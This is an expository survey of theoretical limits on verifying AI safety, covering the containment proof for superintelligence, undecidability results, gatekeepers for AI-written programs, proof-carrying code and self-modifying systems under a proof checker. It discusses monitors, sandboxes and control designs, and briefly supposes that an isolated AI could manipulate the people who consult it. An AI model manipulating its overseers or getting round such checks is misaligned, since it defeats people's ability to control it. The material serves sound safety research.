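The proof in *Superintelligence Cannot be Contained* (Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues, *Journal of Artificial Intelligence Research*, January 2021) models a superintelligence, a hypothetical system far more capable than any human, as a program R. R takes the state of the world D as input and acts on the world according to its output. R is containable if some control strategy blocks its actions whenever running R on D would harm humans, and allows them otherwise. The strategy in the paper needs a procedure that always halts and correctly predicts whether running R on D would harm humans.

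They prove that no such procedure exists for all programs and inputs. The proof uses a program called HaltHarm, which takes a machine T and an input I and does the following:

1. Run T on I.
2. Carry out HarmHumans, an operation that harms humans and takes a finite time.

T has no contact with the outside world, so the first step harms nobody. HaltHarm therefore does harm exactly when T halts on I, and a procedure that could always predict harm would decide the halting problem.

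Alfonseca and colleagues apply this to a superintelligence by assuming that R can simulate a universal Turing machine, that D includes every input such a machine can take, and that R's programming language contains the operation HarmHumans. They conclude that no algorithm can solve the containment problem.

The theorem is correct, but these assumptions are too weak to make any particular superintelligence unpredictable. If we delete the second step of HaltHarm, the remaining program can still run any machine, and its language still contains HarmHumans. But the proof assumes that an isolated machine is harmless, so this program never harms anyone. HaltHarm is unpredictable because the outcome of an arbitrary computation determines whether it acts harmfully. The argument would have to show that a superintelligence's harmful actions must also depend on arbitrary computations in this way.

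Preventing harm can also be easier than predicting it. A monitor could let HaltHarm run and stop it when it reaches HarmHumans. This would prevent all the harm and block nothing else, without determining in advance whether T halts. Real harmful actions aren't labelled this way and may be very hard to recognise, but that difficulty is separate from the proof, which assumes a precise definition of harm.

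A controller that blocks every run it cannot prove harmless never allows a harmful one, though it also blocks some harmless runs. Alfonseca and colleagues overlook this option when they say that, in practice, the best we can hope for is an arbitrarily small but positive error rate in deciding whether a machine is harmful.

### All finite machines

Finite memory removes some causes of undecidability, as the previous section showed. But developers may want a certificate that holds for hardware and environments of any finite size, and Boris Trakhtenbrot's 1950 theorem shows that undecidability then returns.

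The theorem concerns first-order sentences, which combine relations such as "x comes before y" with "and", "not", "for every" and "there is". A finite structure is a finite set of objects and a list of the relations that hold between them. We can check whether a sentence is true in any given finite structure by going through the cases. But no algorithm can determine, for every sentence, whether it is true in all finite structures.

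The proof again starts from a machine M and an input w. We can write a sentence that describes a complete halting run as a table, with a row for each step and a column for each tape cell. The sentence requires that the top row contain w, that each later row follow from the previous one by M's rules, and that M halt in the last row. Only a halting run fits in a finite table, so the sentence is true in some finite structure exactly when M halts on w. Its negation is true in all finite structures exactly when M runs forever. An algorithm that could confirm every sentence true in all finite structures, even if it never answered on other sentences, would therefore confirm every case of non-halting, which is impossible.

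For an AI system, the sentence might mean that if a structure correctly describes the system, its hardware and its surroundings, then nothing unsafe happens. If the language is expressive enough for the construction above, no algorithm can certify every system that is safe in all finite configurations. Checking all configurations up to some size is not enough, because the smallest unsafe one may be larger.

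For a particular system, however, one proof may cover every size. For example, a short induction proves that the sentence "if the objects stand in a line, one of them comes last" is true in every non-empty finite structure. Developers also may not need a certificate for every size, because a deployed system runs on specific hardware. For fixed hardware and a fixed, finite environment, the question is decidable, but answering it may take an impractical amount of computation. Chess, for example, is finite but has roughly 10^44 positions, too many for anyone to examine.

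### Soundness, completeness and tractability

Cost is central to a preprint by an independent researcher, Agarwal (2026), in *No Certificate for Alignment*. Agarwal assumes a mathematically defined alignment score that depends on a system's behaviour on all inputs, and calls a system aligned if its score is close enough to 1. No verifier, Agarwal argues, can have all three of these properties:

- **Soundness:** it never certifies a misaligned system.
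- **Completeness:** it certifies every aligned system.
- **Tractability:** its running time is at most polynomial in the size of the system.

Agarwal offers two separate arguments for this trilemma. The first is computational and combines results from earlier sections. Exact verification of ReLU networks has no polynomial-time algorithm unless P = NP, that is, unless every problem whose solutions are quick to check is also quick to solve. For architectures that can simulate any Turing machine, Rice's theorem rules out a sound and complete verifier that always halts, however slow. Agarwal notes that language models with fixed context windows and finite precision are not in this class, so only the hardness result applies to them. This argument concerns the worst case and holds for requirements at least as hard to check as linear inequalities.

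The other argument is statistical. A verifier that runs in polynomial time can test only finitely many inputs, and two systems may behave identically on all of them although only one is aligned. The verifier has to give both the same verdict, so a sound verifier must reject both, including the aligned one.

Agarwal's example is a family of classifiers with one parameter θ between 0 and 1. A classifier outputs 1 if its input exceeds θ and 0 otherwise. It counts as aligned if it outputs 1 on at least 95% of the inputs between 0 and 1, which means θ is at most 0.05. The classifiers with θ = 0.04 and θ = 0.06 differ only on inputs between those two numbers, so tests on other inputs give the same results for both.

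This reasoning applies only to verifiers that learn about a system by running it. Agarwal's definition gives the verifier the system itself, and a verifier that reads θ can decide by comparing it with 0.05. A single test on the input 0.05 also certifies every aligned classifier except the one with θ = 0.05, because the classifier outputs 1 on that input exactly when θ is below 0.05. Agarwal also proves that a verifier with n tests must wrongly reject all the aligned classifiers in an interval of length at least 1/(2(n + 1)). But that proof sets the boundary between aligned and misaligned after the verifier has chosen its tests, whereas a real verifier knows the requirement in advance.

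Agarwal claims that the statistical barrier would remain even if P = NP. But if P = NP, an algorithm could read a ReLU network's weights and check any linear requirement in polynomial time, so it would have all three properties for those requirements. The statistical barrier therefore applies to testing rather than to verification. It still matters in practice because, as Agarwal observes, current alignment evaluations rely on benchmarks, attempts to provoke bad behaviour and similar tests.

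The preprint also reports an experiment in which Agarwal trained a network with two inputs and 32 hidden ReLU units to output at least 0.5 whenever both inputs were between 0.5 and 1. Interval analysis certified the requirement on a box covering 49% of that region but was inconclusive on boxes covering 64% or more. On the full region, it could prove only that the output was at least 0.0002. Agarwal presents this as the gap that the statistical barrier predicts.

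But interval analysis reads the weights and runs no tests. It fails because it ignores the links between values, as in the earlier example of x − x, and so loses precision. An exact check of this network would be easy. Each hidden unit switches on or off along a line in the input plane, and 32 lines divide a plane into at most 529 regions, so solving at most 529 small linear programs would determine whether the network meets the requirement. The network's 95% accuracy on a grid of test points is not enough to determine this.

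### Kolmogorov complexity

In another preprint, *Incompleteness of AI Safety Verification via Kolmogorov Complexity*, Hasan (2026) claims that verification has a limit that would remain even with unlimited computing power. The Kolmogorov complexity K(x) of a string x is the length of the shortest program that outputs it. A string of a million zeros has low complexity, since a short loop prints it. A list of a million coin-toss results almost certainly has a complexity close to a million bits, because no much shorter program outputs it.

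Hasan encodes a single interaction with an AI system as a string x, which contains the input, the system's output and a policy. P(x) is the statement that the output complies with the policy. The verifier is a formal theory that proves only true statements, and an algorithm can list its proofs. The verifier certifies an interaction if it can prove P(x).

The theorem is that, for all sufficiently large n, the theory cannot prove any statement of the form "P(x) and K(x) > n". Hasan's proof follows an argument that Gregory Chaitin published in 1974. Suppose the theory could prove such statements for arbitrarily large n. Then we could write a program that searches through all proofs until it finds a proof of such a statement for a given n, and then outputs x. The program consists of a fixed-length search procedure and the number n, which takes about log₂ n bits. If the search procedure takes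 10,000 bits and n is a million, the program is roughly 10,020 bits long. Yet it outputs a string whose complexity is supposed to exceed a million bits, which is a contradiction.

The theorem concerns proofs that an interaction is both compliant and above a given complexity. It does not imply, as Hasan infers, that no verifier can certify all compliant interactions above that complexity, because a certificate needs to show only that the interaction is compliant. Suppose the input is a million bits of camera data, the output is a stopping distance, and the policy requires at least 50 metres. The interaction may have a complexity of about a million bits, but the verifier only has to check that the stopping distance is at least 50 metres.

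The example also meets Hasan's assumption that compliant interactions are plentiful. The assumption requires that, for infinitely many lengths, at least a fixed fraction of all strings of that length are compliant interactions, which holds here because the camera data can be anything. More generally, if an algorithm can check whether an output complies with a policy, a record of its calculation is a proof, and a theory that can express such calculations can certify every compliant interaction. Some policies have no such algorithm, for example "the program that the system wrote never crashes". A verifier will miss some compliant interactions under that policy, but this follows from the undecidability of halting, without any appeal to complexity.

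Hasan recommends that each output carry its own proof of compliance. This may be good practice, but it would not avoid the claimed limit. By Hasan's definition, the verifier already certifies every interaction for which a proof exists, so no proof exists for the interactions it cannot certify.

### From every system to one system

The theorem about HaltHarm and Trakhtenbrot's theorem both rule out a single procedure that is right about every member of a class. In February 2021, the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) at the University of Cambridge objected that developers want to verify particular programs. Its *Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'* (2021), a web article without peer review, gives the example of a program that prints "I am not dangerous" and stops. Rice's theorem does not make this program unpredictable. Similarly, Pythagoras' theorem has a proof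 even though no procedure can prove or refute every mathematical statement. Developers can also write programs so that they are easier to verify.

This objection is logically correct. A fixed yes-or-no question about one program is trivially decidable, as the discussion of Rice's theorem explained, but that gives no reason to believe either answer. A developer needs a proof in a theory that people accept, and the general theorems do not determine whether such a proof exists for a given system or how hard it would be to find.

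Proving whether a program halts can be very hard even when the program is tiny. Alfonseca and colleagues discuss busy beavers, which are the Turing machines that leave the most symbols on the tape, of all the n-state machines that halt when started on a blank tape. No algorithm can recognise the busy beavers for every n. In 2021, mathematicians had identified them only for machines with fewer than five states, and had been unable to prove that about 40 five-state machines run forever. An online collaboration, the Busy Beaver Challenge, settled the five-state case in 2024 with a computer-checked proof. Alfonseca and colleagues say that undecidability does not make the problem unsolvable for any particular n, but that the method needed must become more complex without limit as n grows.

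CSER's distinction between all programs and one program does not fully answer the proof by Alfonseca and colleagues, because HaltHarm is one program and only its input varies. Whether the proof applies depends on which question the verifier has to answer about the program.

| Question | Status |
|---|---|
| Does HaltHarm do harm on a given input? | No algorithm answers this for every input |
| Does HaltHarm do harm on at least one input? | Provably yes, for example when T halts at once |
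| Does HaltHarm do harm on any input if we delete its second step? | Provably no, if isolated computation is harmless |

Certifying a system before deployment usually means checking whether it can ever do harm. HaltHarm can, so a verifier can reject it. The undecidable question arises only if someone wants to use HaltHarm anyway and to allow all of its harmless runs and none of its harmful ones.

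A verifier can nevertheless fail on one particular, harmless program. Panigrahy and Sharan (2025), in *Limitations on Accurate, Trusted, Human-Level Reasoning*, prove this in a paper for the peer-reviewed proceedings of FORC 2026, a conference on responsible computing. They consider a verifier A that may abstain but never makes a false claim, and the property of halting on every input. From A's text they construct a program G. Its input is a program P and a text T that may or may not be a record of A's run on P. G does the following:

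1. If T is not a valid record of A's run on P, stop.
2. If the record does not end with A certifying P, stop.
3. Otherwise, run P on the pair (P, T) and return something different from its output.

G halts on every input, because it runs P only if A has certified that P always halts, and A is never wrong. But A cannot certify G. If it did, there would be a record T of that run. Given the pair (G, T) as input, G would reach the third step, run itself on the same input and return something different from its own output, which is impossible.

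Anyone who trusts A can follow this proof and conclude that G always halts. Panigrahy and Sharan therefore say that a verifier cannot be accurate, trusted and capable of human-level reasoning all at once. They define human-level reasoning as solving every problem for which a human has a provably correct solution. They distinguish their result from John Lucas and Roger Penrose's arguments that human minds surpass all machines, because the proof about G assumes that A is accurate. They also extend the result to other properties of programs, including some that matter for safety.

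A second verifier could also certify G by taking A's accuracy as an axiom, but it would fail on another program constructed from its own text. Each verifier of this kind misses some program, but the proof does not produce a program that all of them miss.

### Systems that write and run programs

Alfonseca and colleagues anticipate the objection that verification works on restricted programs. They reply that a superintelligence could not be restricted this way and still help with problems such as epidemics, poverty and climate change. It would use a Turing-complete programming language, have powerful sensors and take the state of the world as its input. It might also run any program as a subroutine, so a guarantee for the system would seem to require one for every program.

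CSER answers that developers could build an AI system that does not run arbitrary subroutines, because the problems people want to solve are not arbitrary. A person with pencil and paper can in principle carry out any program, but people choose which procedures to follow for a reason. CSER adds that a system's behaviour may still be hard to predict in practice, and it regards this unpredictability as a serious source of risk.

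The language a system is written in does little to support the reply by Alfonseca and colleagues, because the program that prints "I am not dangerous" may also be written in a Turing-complete language. Their reply is stronger for a system that runs new programs without checking them and lets the results determine its actions. Such a system can contain HaltHarm as a special case, and then no algorithm can predict its effects on every input.

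Developers could still prove that a system of this kind is safe by limiting what the new programs can do. The system might run any program in isolation and pass on only results that satisfy a fixed, checkable rule. Alternatively, it might run a program only if it comes with a proof that it is safe. With either design, one proof can cover programs that nobody has written yet, provided that the isolation or the proof checker works as intended. However, the system will sometimes refuse a safe program or result. Rice's theorem implies that a proof checker cannot avoid this entirely, but it does not determine how much useful work these refusals will prevent.

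An isolated AI system might still manipulate the people who consult it, a problem separate from undecidability. Alfonseca and colleagues cite an experiment suggesting that a system that only answers questions could do this, and the philosopher Nick Bostrom's argument that even a minimal communication channel cannot fully guarantee safety. Proving that every output is a well-formed answer would not rule out manipulation. The fixed rule would have to describe which answers are harmful, and nobody has a formal definition of a harmful answer.

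### Systems that modify themselves

An AI system might also replace its own program. Suppose a fixed rule turns each program into its next version, and the result depends only on what the original program computes. Then whether the two versions have the same safety status, both safe or both unsafe, is a semantic property of the original. If some programs have this property and others don't, Rice's theorem implies that no algorithm can decide it for every program.

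An algorithm can sometimes determine whether a system already known to be safe will stay safe, even when the question is undecidable for systems in general. Let "safe" mean that a program returns an output on every input, and let the rule keep the program's output on input 0 and make it run forever on all other inputs. Every program is unsafe after this change, so a program known to be safe will always lose its safety. The general question is undecidable only because it includes programs whose present safety is unknown.

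The conclusion does hold under other rules, though. The earlier program, which simulates a machine M for n steps and returns 7 if M has halted by then and 0 if not, is easy to certify because it always halts and only returns 0 or 7. Suppose the next version runs the original on 0, 1, 2 and so on until the original returns 7, and then does harm. The new version does harm exactly when M halts, so no algorithm can predict, for every certified program of this form, whether its next version will be safe.

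This rule installs the new version without checking it. A system could instead keep its current version running until a proof checker accepts a proof that the next one is safe. If the first version is safe and no version can alter or bypass the checker, every later version is safe, by the same induction that proved x is never negative in the counting loop. The system can keep changing indefinitely without anyone having to predict its future versions. The checker will reject some safe versions, and it may take a long time to find a proof for a safe improvement.

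A proof checker can be less capable than the system it supervises, because the system has to find the proof and the checker only has to verify each step. The checker can be a small program that always halts. It is therefore not subject to the objection, which some people raise, that a supervisor must be as capable as the system it supervises and so needs its own supervisor, and so on without end.

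Gödel's second incompleteness theorem limits how a system can replace its checker. A consistent theory that includes basic arithmetic cannot prove its own consistency, so the checker cannot accept a replacement if that requires proving, within the checker's own theory, that this theory or a stronger one is consistent. Someone outside the system would have to decide whether to trust the new checker.

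## Proofs of what restricted systems and time limits make checkable

The impossibility proofs in the previous section mostly concern programs with no limit on running time or memory. Real computers are finite, so people often reply that every question about a real system is decidable in principle. Others accept the general theorems but avoid their conditions by building systems that always halt or by requiring developers to supply a proof with each program.

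### What a finite record can settle

Pérez-Acle (2026), in *No finite rulebook can certify every safe program*, considers a gatekeeper that decides whether to run programs that an AI assistant has written. The gatekeeper may read each program and test it for any length of time. It enforces one of these rules:

- Safety: the program never performs a certain forbidden operation.
- Confidentiality: the program publishes the same sequence of values whichever value a secret bit has.
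- Response: the program eventually returns an answer on every input.

The gatekeeper can establish only confirmable facts, because every verdict needs a certificate and a search through all possible certificates would eventually confirm any program that has one. Safety violations are confirmable, since the number of steps before the forbidden operation is a certificate, but compliance is not confirmable, for the same reason that no procedure can confirm the absence of crashes for every program that never crashes.

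Pérez-Acle proves that neither compliance nor violations are confirmable for confidentiality and response, using four programs whose behaviour depends on whether a given machine halts on a given input.

| Program | If M halts | If M never halts |
|---|---|---|
| Run M on w, then publish the secret bit | Leaks the secret | Keeps the secret |
| If the bit is 0, publish 0 at once. If it is 1, run M on w and then publish 0 | Keeps the secret | Leaks the secret |
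| On input n, run M on w for n steps. Loop forever if it has halted, and otherwise return 0 | Fails on all large inputs | Answers every input |
| On any input, run M on w and then return 0 | Answers every input | Answers no input |

No procedure can confirm every case of compliance with either rule, or every violation of either rule. Such a procedure would confirm one of the outcomes in the last column whenever it occurred, and would therefore confirm every case of non-halting, which is impossible.

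Some leaks do have certificates. If a program publishes 3 for one value of the secret and 5 in the same place for the other, a finite record of the two runs proves the leak. In the second row, however, one run publishes a value and the other may or may not publish one later. Pérez-Acle's observer sees the published values but not their timing, and cannot tell whether a silent program has stopped or is still running. Other definitions of confidentiality may give different results.

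Pérez-Acle also proves a theorem about rules that depend only on a program's visible behaviour. Compliance with such a rule can be confirmed exactly when an algorithm can list finite records of events such that a program complies if and only if its behaviour includes one of them. "Never performs the forbidden operation" fails this test because a program that has complied so far may still perform the operation later. "Answers every input" fails because a finite record covers only finitely many inputs.

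Therefore, compliance and violations can't both be confirmed for any rule of this kind, unless every program complies with it or every program violates it. A program that does nothing visible either complies or violates the rule, and a finite record is never enough to tell it apart from a program that is about to act.

Pérez-Acle advises rule-makers to require a program to do something visible, such as publishing a signed statement before it acts. People can then confirm that the program complied, and nothing it does later can undo that. But such a rule may be much weaker than the prohibition it replaces, because a program can publish the statement and then do harm.

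The limit also applies to some short, readable programs. One of Pérez-Acle's examples checks whether each even number, starting from 4, is the sum of two primes, and performs the forbidden operation if it finds one that is not. The program is safe if and only if Goldbach's conjecture, which is still unproven, is true. Mathematicians have found no counterexample below 4 × 10^18, so any feasible test run will find nothing wrong, but a certificate of safety would prove the conjecture.

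### Finite machines and time limits

Finite memory makes safety decidable. A machine with m bits of memory has at most 2^m states. If it receives no further input and has not performed the forbidden operation after 2^m steps, it has repeated a state and will repeat the same cycle forever. A verifier can therefore run the program for 2^m steps and check whether it performs the operation. But even with 80 bits of memory, this can take 2^80 steps, or about 38 million years at a billion steps a second.

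A clever checker might hope to save time by reading the program instead of running it. Pérez-Acle proves that no checker can do so for every program. Suppose a checker D always determines correctly whether a program performs the forbidden operation within T steps. By Kleene's theorem, which appeared earlier in the proof about best analyses, a program can refer to its own code, so we can write a program that does the following:

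1. Run D on this program's own code, with the limit T.
2. If D permits the program, perform the forbidden operation. Otherwise, stop.

If D reached its verdict with enough time left for the second step, the verdict would be wrong either way. D is always correct, so it must take too long to leave the program time to act within T steps. Running D inside another program may slow it down, so the theorem guarantees only that D needs at least a fixed fraction of T steps on a machine that simulates programs efficiently. The fraction depends on the checker and the machine. The program is short, because its length grows only with the number of digits in T.

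Pérez-Acle tried this construction on eight gatekeepers, with limits T from 8 to 1,024 steps. The one that simulated a program for the full T steps was right about its own adversary every time, and took T + 1 steps to do it. The other seven, including one that simulated T/2 steps, one that searched the code for the forbidden operation and one that flipped a coin, were wrong every time.

The theorem concerns checkers that must answer correctly for every program. For a particular program, a short proof may cover a very long run. For example, a loop that counts to 2^80 and contains no forbidden operation can be proved safe without running it. A checker can use such shortcuts if it is allowed to answer "unknown" when none applies.

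The theorem matters less in practice when the time limit is short. A sandbox, which runs a program in isolation, can run it for T steps and block the forbidden operation if it occurs. This takes about as much computation as the best always-correct check and prevents the same violations, provided that the sandbox can recognise the operation. However, Pérez-Acle's safety rule concerns a single run on a fixed input. Checking a system that accepts any 100-bit input may require covering 2^100 runs.

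*Machines that halt resolve the undecidability of artificial intelligence alignment* (Melo, Máximo and colleagues, 2025) gives a different answer to the point about finite computers, arguing that checking one computer requires a much larger one, which requires a still larger one, and so on without end. But the checking computer doesn't need much more memory. To follow one run of a machine with m bits, it needs a copy of the machine's state and a counter that goes up to 2^m, which together take a little over 2m bits, plus room for the program. Pérez-Acle proves that an always-correct checker needs at least about m bits. The main obstacle is time. The endless sequence is also unnecessary, because people can prove that a simple simulator works correctly without running it through all its states.

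These arguments assume a fixed limit on memory or time. In *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic*, Gumbau Mezquita (2026) cites Trakhtenbrot's theorem, which rules out a general algorithm for certifying guarantees that cover hardware of every finite size, even though each machine is finite.

### How often random programs cause trouble

Because the proofs use specially constructed programs, Pérez-Acle also measured how often short tests fail on random ones. The experiment used a simple machine with instructions to copy, compare and change numbers, jump, publish a value, perform the forbidden operation or return. Pérez-Acle generated 200,000 programs at each even length from 4 to 24 instructions, 2.2 million in all, and tested them for 4 to 4,096 steps.

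To measure the errors, Pérez-Acle needed to know each program's true status. The experiment counted a program as settled only if its run halted, repeated a state or entered a cycle that a sound method could recognise, or if its text was enough to decide the question. For example, a program without the forbidden instruction is certainly safe. The error counts exclude all other programs.

Of the programs, 1.6% were unsafe, and most violations came early. An eight-step test missed none of the unsafe programs with four instructions but missed 30.2% of those with 24. For programs with 24 instructions, a 16-step test missed 2.9% of the unsafe ones and a 32-step test missed 0.2%. In the whole sample, a 64-step test missed two unsafe programs, and tests of 128 steps or more missed none.

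Longer tests did not remove the errors for confidentiality. From 64 steps on, the test wrongly rejected between 0.03% and 0.37% of compliant programs, depending on their length. It rejected 5,433 compliant programs at 1,024 steps and 5,434 at 4,096. All the rejected programs published the same endless sequence for both values of the secret, but at different speeds. Whenever the test stopped, one run had published more than the other, which looked like a leak.

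These results show that the difficult cases are rare among random sequences of instructions, and Pérez-Acle concludes that the obstruction is "adversarial, not typical". But we can infer little from random programs about the programs an AI system would write. A useful program often runs for a long time before it does anything visible, whereas a random one tends to stop or fall into a short cycle. Anyone can defeat a 128-step test by putting a longer loop before the forbidden operation. Excluding unsettled programs also removes those most like the hard cases in the theorems, so the true error rates may be higher.

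### A checkable list of programs to admit

Suppose a gatekeeper must admit some programs, because users depend on them, and refuse others. It needs only a checkable list that contains all of the first group and none of the second. The list may include or omit other harmless programs, so the gatekeeper does not have to classify every program.

Pérez-Acle proves that a gatekeeper that always answers can meet both requirements exactly when some decidable set lies between the programs it must admit and the programs it may admit. If the gatekeeper may leave some programs unanswered forever, the set between them need only be confirmable. When the gatekeeper must admit every compliant program, this reduces to a result in *Computability Classes for Enforcement Mechanisms* (Hamlen, Morrisett and Schneider) about which policies a check before execution can enforce.

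The theorem follows almost directly from the definitions, but it shows that a designer has to find a recognisable form for the programs users need. Pérez-Acle gives the example of programs that load a number and return it. A gatekeeper can recognise them from their two instructions, and they obey all three rules. If users might need any safe program at all, no such list exists.

A simple list of permitted machines can exclude many that are safe. Pérez-Acle examined every possible machine with three, four or five states in a simple finite model, including 5,153,632 machines with five states. A list that admitted only machines without the forbidden operation covered 71.9% of the safe machines with three states and 47.3% of those with five. For confidentiality, a list of machines that never publish anything covered 35.3% and 10.9% of the compliant machines, respectively. All these machines can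 be checked exactly, so the losses come from the simplicity of the lists, not from undecidability.

Randomness does not help the gatekeeper classify every program. If a method that flips coins gave the right answer with probability at least 2/3 for every program, an algorithm could work through its possible coin flips until one answer's total probability exceeded 1/2. That answer would always be correct, so the algorithm would decide an undecidable question.

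### Systems built to halt

Melo and colleagues accept that no algorithm can decide whether an arbitrary AI system is aligned. They assume that a computable function, the judge, can determine whether an output is acceptable for a given input, and they call a system aligned if its output meets the judge's criteria on every input. They recommend building systems to have this property from the start instead of testing arbitrary systems afterwards.

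One way to guarantee a property is to start with a finite set of components that have it and combine them only by operations that preserve it. Infinitely many systems can be built this way, and all of them have the property. For halting, suitable operations are easy to find. A layer of a neural network takes a fixed amount of computation, so a network with finitely many layers always halts.

Other properties are harder to preserve. Suppose two components each recommend a drug dose, and neither ever recommends more than the safe maximum of 5 mg. A system that adds their recommendations may still give 10 mg. The general argument does not prove that any particular way of combining components is safe, so the designer needs a separate proof for each one.

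Melo and colleagues also describe a filter that works with any model that halts. A judge checks each output, and the system replaces any unacceptable one with a fallback that the judge accepts, so every final output is acceptable. This guarantee is only as good as the judge, and Melo and colleagues say that defining the judge is the main practical difficulty. The system may also be useless if it uses the fallback often.

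A language model might never produce the token that ends its text, so the surrounding software stops it after a fixed number of tokens. But an AI agent calls the model repeatedly, and this outer loop may run forever even if each call halts. A judge that approves individual outputs may also miss harm that results from several acceptable outputs in a row. Melo and colleagues therefore want the whole agent to reach a final state within a limited number of steps, which a global counter could enforce.

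They go on to claim that guaranteed halting makes alignment and other non-trivial properties decidable. This is not true in general. A counterexample is the program from earlier sections that simulates a machine M on an input w for a given number of steps t. With 1 and 0 as its outputs, it computes

f(t) = 1 if M halts on w within t steps, and f(t) = 0 otherwise.

The program halts on every t, and it returns 0 on every input exactly when M never halts on w, so no algorithm can decide whether a program returns 0 on every input, even if it is only given programs that always halt. Pérez-Acle uses the same function to show that halting on every input is not enough to make the property decidable.

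Each value of f is easy to find in principle, but the property concerns infinitely many values. In Melo and colleagues' terms, the judge might approve 0 and reject 1. The system would always halt and the judge could evaluate any output, but no algorithm could determine in every case whether the judge would approve all its outputs.

Two stronger restrictions do make the property decidable. The first limits the length of the input. Melo and colleagues point out that a network with L input bits has only 2^L possible inputs, so a verifier can try them all. For f with 64-bit inputs, a single run at the largest t is enough, because f stays at 1 once it reaches 1. That run could take about 1.8 × 10^19 steps, or 585 years at a billion steps a second.

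The other restriction is a time limit that is the same for every input. A program that must stop after T steps can read at most T symbols, so only finitely many input prefixes matter. This argument does not apply to the function f, because its running time grows with t. The global counter that Melo and colleagues propose would therefore work if its limit is fixed, but the claim that halting alone is enough is false. A run of 2^80 steps, which they suggest as an example of a tractable scale, is far too long to simulate step by step.

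Melo and colleagues also propose giving a system an incentive to stop, without forcing it to. The system receives a reward R(s) for reaching a state s, minus a penalty C(t) that grows with its running time t. If the reward never exceeds 100 and the penalty after t hours is e^t, the penalty exceeds any possible reward after about 4.6 hours. A system that maximises reward minus penalty therefore has a reason to stop, but whether a trained system maximises the function its designers chose is part of the alignment problem. A counter outside the system works whether or not the system maximises that function. Neither method prevents harm that occurs before the system halts.

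### Restricted languages

A programming language can build such limits into every program. If the language allows only forward jumps, no instruction can run twice, so a program with 50 instructions halts within 50 steps. The Berkeley Packet Filter (BPF) used such a language in the 1990s for small programs that select network packets. If the inputs to such a program have a bounded size, it is decidable whether the program can ever break a rule.

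Deciding the question may still take a long time, because each branch can double the number of paths through a program, and thirty branches can produce about a billion paths. The restriction also excludes ordinary loops unless the programmer writes out every pass, which requires knowing the maximum number of passes in advance.

A weaker restriction may ensure that every program halts without making program properties decidable. If the language requires only that each loop's bound be fixed before the loop starts, a program can still compute f by simulating M in a loop that runs t times.

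### Code that carries its own proof

Developers can keep a more powerful language if they provide a proof that each program is safe. Necula and Lee (1996), in *Safe Kernel Extensions Without Run-Time Checking*, developed this idea for operating systems. The kernel, the central program of an operating system, may want to run code from an untrusted application without exposing its own memory to damage. With proof-carrying code, the process works as follows:

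1. The kernel's designer publishes a safety policy. This includes the rules of proof, the conditions that the kernel guarantees when it starts the code, and a procedure that turns any program into a logical statement implying that the program is safe.
2. The developer applies the procedure to the program, finds a proof of the resulting statement and attaches it to the code.
3. The kernel computes the statement again from the code it has received and checks that the attached proof proves exactly that statement.
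4. If the proof is valid, the kernel runs the code as often as needed without further checks.

Necula and Lee illustrate this with a table in the kernel's memory. Each entry has a tag at some address r and a data word at address r + 8. The kernel guarantees that the program may read both words and may write the data word if the tag is not 0. The program adds 1 to the data word when writing is allowed. The table below shows, in simplified form, what each instruction requires.

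| Instruction | Requirement |
|---|---|
| Load the data word | r + 8 must be readable |
| Load the tag | r must be readable |
| Add 1 to the loaded data | None |
| If the tag is 0, skip the next instruction | The next requirement applies only if the tag is not 0 |
| Store the result as the data word | r + 8 must be writable |

All the requirements follow from the kernel's guarantees, and the proof records the steps. If someone removes the tag test, the store becomes unconditional, and the statement to be proved changes to require that r + 8 is always writable. The old proof no longer matches the statement, and no new one exists because the kernel doesn't guarantee this. If someone changes both the code and the proof and the check still succeeds, the new program is also safe.

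Checking a supplied proof is decidable because the proof is finite and the checker only has to confirm that each step follows from earlier ones by a published rule. Necula and Lee's checker took about five pages of code. However, no algorithm can find a proof for every safe program.

Necula's later paper, *Proof-Carrying Code*, requires the developer to supply an invariant for every loop, which is an inductive description of the kind discussed earlier. The logical statement is then that the invariant holds when the loop begins and that each pass preserves it. The developer may use slow analyses or insight to find the invariant, while the kernel only checks the result.

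Necula and Lee tested the method on four packet filters of 8 to 47 instructions. Their theorem prover took 5 to 10 seconds to find a proof when it needed no human help, and the kernel checked a proof in 0.8 to 2.4 milliseconds. The filters then ran about ten times faster than equivalent BPF programs, which an interpreter checked as they ran. After 1,200 packets, little more than a second of traffic on the network they measured, one filter had saved as much time as the kernel had spent checking its proof.

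These programs were very small and had no loops, and the policy covered only memory access and termination. Necula and Lee considered generating proofs automatically to be one of the most serious obstacles to wider use. A valid proof guarantees only what the policy states, so a packet filter that rejects every packet satisfies the policy. An error in the policy or in its model of the processor can make a valid proof worthless.

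Proof-carrying code rejects some safe programs because their developers have no proof of safety. No choice of proof rules can avoid this entirely. The set of programs with a valid proof is confirmable but the set of safe programs is not, so if the rules are sound, some safe programs have no valid proof. There are infinitely many of these, since adding finitely many programs to a confirmable set leaves it confirmable. Pérez-Acle shows how to construct one from the proof checker. The program searches for a proof of its own safety and performs the forbidden operation if it finds one. If the rules are sound, no such proof exists, so the program searches forever and is safe.

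The missing program need not be much longer than the checker. In a test with four simple checkers of 64 to 409 characters, the construction added 938 to 949 characters. For a large checker, this addition would be negligible.

A safe program that has been refused can sometimes be rewritten so that it is accepted and still does the same thing. Necula notes that a developer can make a proof easier by inserting run-time tests, such as checking that an array index is within bounds before using it. For a simple prohibition, this always works in principle. The developer replaces the forbidden operation with an instruction to stop, which makes the new program trivially safe. If the original was safe, it never reached that operation, so the two programs behave identically. The Goldbach program can be made acceptable this way without a proof of the conjecture.

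This repair works only if a program can recognise when it is about to perform the forbidden operation. Hamlen and colleagues characterise exactly which policies can be enforced by rewriting programs. The response rule is harder to enforce without changing what safe programs do, because no test can always determine that an answer will never come. A developer could add a time limit and a default answer, but this would sometimes replace a correct answer that the original program would have returned later.

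## Over-approximation of neural networks and its proven imprecision

A verifier can always compute the exact range of a ReLU network's outputs, but the problem is co-NP-complete and often takes too long to solve for the result to be useful. Salman, Yang and colleagues (2019) report in *A Convex Relaxation Barrier to Tight Robustness Verification of Neural Networks* that Reluplex, an early exact verifier, can need several hours to analyse one example on a network with 300 units. Many tools therefore compute an over-approximation by passing a description of all the permitted inputs through the network layer by layer.

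The requirement is usually robustness, which means the network's classification of an image stays the same as long as no pixel changes by more than a small amount. If the correct class has the highest score everywhere in the final description, the network is robust around that image. Otherwise the answer is "unknown".

### Intervals and triangles

Interval bound propagation, the method that needs the least computation, keeps one interval for each unit. It computes the upper end of a weighted sum from the upper end of every input with a positive weight and the lower end of every input with a negative weight, and does the reverse for the lower end. ReLU turns an interval [l, u] into [ReLU(l), ReLU(u)].

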